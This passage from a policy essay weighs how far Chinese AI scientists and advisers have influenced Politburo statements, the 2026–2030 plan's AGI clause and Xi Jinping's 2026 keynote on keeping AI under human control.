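The word "unprecedented" caused the most excitement. Xi said AI brought unprecedented opportunities and also "unprecedented risks and challenges". Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment called this Xi's most direct acknowledgement of AI safety concerns up to that point, and expected regulation to follow soon. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI noticed that the leadership had never described AI's risks this way before. They were impressed that the readout had a whole paragraph on safety, since such documents usually have only a sentence or two.

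They differed over what it meant. Singer saw a safety movement that was gaining influence but still in the minority. Wagner and Zhou thought Xi had amplified an existing position rather than changed direction, since he named no technology and didn't describe how things could go wrong. They considered it "plausible—though unconfirmed" that the session had covered the most extreme risks. Their caution was sensible, because Xi paired unprecedented risks with unprecedented opportunities and may have chosen the word for symmetry. But he raised loss of control at another session nine months later, which makes their guess about the agenda seem more likely.

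Singer also suggested that Xi had borrowed the idea of AI as a "global public good" from the statement that Chinese and Western scientists, including the advisers Andrew Yao, Zeng Yi and Xue Lan, signed in Venice in 2024. The link is possible but weak. The Venice statement is about AI *safety* as a public good, while Xi described AI itself as one, and Chinese diplomats had talked about providing "international public goods" for years before Venice.

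### AGI without a lecture

In late April 2023, a Politburo meeting on the economy called for China to "pay attention to the development of AGI", build an ecosystem for innovation and guard against risks, according to Jiang and Feng's translation in *China's leadership wants to embrace AI advances but also control risks*. They report that AGI had not previously appeared in a Politburo statement.

No known lecture explains it. The People's Daily Online list has three study sessions between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and this meeting. At two of them, the members spoke only to one another. At the third, in February, Gong Qihuang, a physicist and the president of Peking University, lectured on basic research. There is no evidence that Gong mentioned AGI, though he could have, since Zhu Songchun worked at his university and made his proposal for a national AGI programme two weeks later.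 The leaders could also have heard about the subject through the news, which was covering ChatGPT everywhere.

This episode counts against the view that leaders learn about AI mainly from lectures. The Politburo took a position on general AI in 2023 and held a session on AI two years later, by which time the term had disappeared from the public record. The leaders could have got the idea in 2023 from a ministry, an internal report, foreign news or their own staff. The episode also counts slightly against the announcement account, because if the 2025 session was meant to publicise existing policy, the organisers apparently didn't see AGI as the part to publicise.

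What they meant is also uncertain. In spring 2023 an official might well have used the ambiguous Chinese term for systems like ChatGPT. Jiang and Feng themselves describe AGI as a more powerful version of current AI, which would be far less capable than a machine that can do most of what people do.

The 2026–2030 plan has the same ambiguity, but "AGI" is still the better translation. A commenter in the online discussion *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* argues that the Chinese phrase has been in AI plans since 2017 and may only mean general-purpose AI. The sentence that follows the phrase in the plan, quoted in ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, supports the commenter because it uses the same two characters for "general-purpose" large models. But the drafters wanted China to "explore pathways toward" this kind of AI, which they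 would not need to do for general-purpose chatbots that already exist.

Even then, the clause is less than half a sentence in a document of about 140 pages. Analysts disagree about how much this matters. The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) argues that Beijing has long-term development goals, while Silicon Valley pursues superintelligence. Dean Ball, an American AI policy analyst quoted by ChinaTalk, said in December 2025 that China didn't seem very "AGI-pilled", slang for convinced that AGI is coming and will change everything. Johnson, by contrast, calls AGI a top-priority party project and traces it partly to the 2018 Politburo session, though that session's readout doesn't contain the term. After the Chinese model Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, another article in The Wire China said that people had mistaken Beijing's interest in using AI for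 a lack of interest in frontier AI.

A government can fund AGI research without its leaders expecting AGI soon, so Johnson could be right about the programmes and Ball about the leaders' beliefs. If the leaders do take AGI seriously, their advisers may not be the reason. Triolo wrote in 2025 that China's leaders were increasingly worried that the United States meant to race to AGI and use it to gain a decisive advantage over China. A leader who believed this would take AGI seriously because the United States did, whatever Zheng or Gao said about it.

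### Xi on human control

Xi's keynote of 17 July 2026 is the leadership's fullest public statement on controlling AI. He told governments to ensure that AI is always under human control. In the Chinese text, he also said AI should become a "trusted tool" for humanity. That seems inconsistent with his earlier question about how people should get along with machines once they begin to think. The official English *Full text* (2026) phrases the question as how to get along with "thinking machines", as if they already existed.

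Parts of the speech resemble what several advisers had already said. The sentence on human control goes back to the 2021 norms from Xue Lan's committee. Zeng Yi had described AGI as a tool in *People's Daily* that January. Xi also distinguished "inherent and secondary" risks, roughly those from the technology itself and those from its use. In DigiChina's forum on the speech, Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS saw this as a possible sign that Xi worries about flaws in model design. The revised AI Safety Governance Framework of September 2025 had already used similar categories, so a speechwriter could have found them there without consulting any scientist.

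Xi is first known to have used the phrase "loss of control" about technology at the January session where Yu lectured. Six months earlier, Wei Kai of Yu's academy had signed a scientists' statement on uncontrollable AI. Yu's team might therefore have put the idea into the lecture, and this is the strongest case for influence by any of the three Politburo lecturers. But the 2025 framework already contained the idea, and Xi's staff probably drafted his speech before the session. The chance that the lecture led Xi to use the phrase is perhaps one in five, though this is a guess.

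Analysts can explain Xi's stronger language without crediting his advisers. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group wrote in the forum that leaders used to mention safety last, if at all. She thought Beijing had treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem while Chinese models lagged, and took it more seriously once they approached the frontier. She thought it also wanted credibility as a global leader. A week before the keynote, Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) described Xi's tone as moving from "might go wrong" to "is going wrong".

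The more worried scientists' influence seems to have limits. In April, Yao and Zhang Yaqin signed the London statement, which asked for special care over open-weight models. Three months later Xi encouraged open source as part of AI's development. The advisers' general concern about control had reached his speech by some route, but their request to restrict something China is good at had not. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China took Xi's support for open source as a sign that Beijing wasn't ready to give it up, partly because free Chinese models make other countries dependent on Chinese technology.

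In October 2026 Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang, who has heard several AI scientists speak, met a group of foreign executives and academics chaired by Tim Cook of Apple. According to Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier discusses AI with Tsinghua SEM advisory board members* (2026), Ding called AI a key force in a new technological revolution and industrial transformation. Xi had said nearly the same thing in 2018. Ding was being polite to investors, so the remark is weak evidence of his private opinions, but it shows no sign that eight years of briefings had changed how he talks in public.

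### Which beliefs travel

The advisers' beliefs about priorities reach the leaders most easily. China's leaders almost certainly want domestic chips, more computing power and AI in every industry, since they constantly say so and spend money on these goals. Gao, Sun and Yu want the same. It is much less likely that these advisers persuaded them, since Xi was demanding control of core technologies in 2018 and American export controls have since given the leaders a stronger reason than any lecture could. Scientists can still influence the details, such as how to connect data centres or which research to fund. There is a fair chance that they do, mostly by working with ministries over several years.

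Categories of risk also reach the leaders fairly well. Experts wrote about human control, early warning and loss of control before Xi used the words, and at least one sentence on human control passed from their text into his. We can be fairly confident that he took up their wording, but less confident that he meant the same thing by it. Arcesati points out that an essay in the party's main theory journal, published the day before Xi's keynote, seemed to define human control broadly, as preserving people's judgement and power in an age of AI. That definition overlaps with Zeng's fear that people will hand their decisions to machines. The fear that a machine will resist being switched off is a different concern, and Xi hasn't said which he has in mind.

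The advisers' opinions about how to reach AGI are much harder to detect in policy. The 2026 plan's "pathways" and Xi's "diverse technology routes" suggest that officials want to keep their options open. Scientists who doubt that language models are enough may have influenced them, but any ministry unsure which technology would win would write much the same.

None of these readouts or speeches contains a date for AGI, and there is no good evidence that any leader has accepted a forecast from Zeng, Yao, Zheng or anyone else. A date is the kind of claim that drafters would argue about and a reviewer would cut. Leaders also have little reason to repeat a date in public, because it could turn out to be wrong, alarm people or encourage a rival to go faster.

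Xi has also not spoken publicly about superintelligence, meaning machines that surpass people in nearly everything, or about an intelligence explosion like the one in the paper Gao signed, although Zeng's warning appeared in *People's Daily*. The chance that the whole Politburo shares those fears is probably quite low. The chance that a few members do is much harder to estimate, because leaders who had dismissed the argument would sound the same in public as leaders who discussed it only in private.
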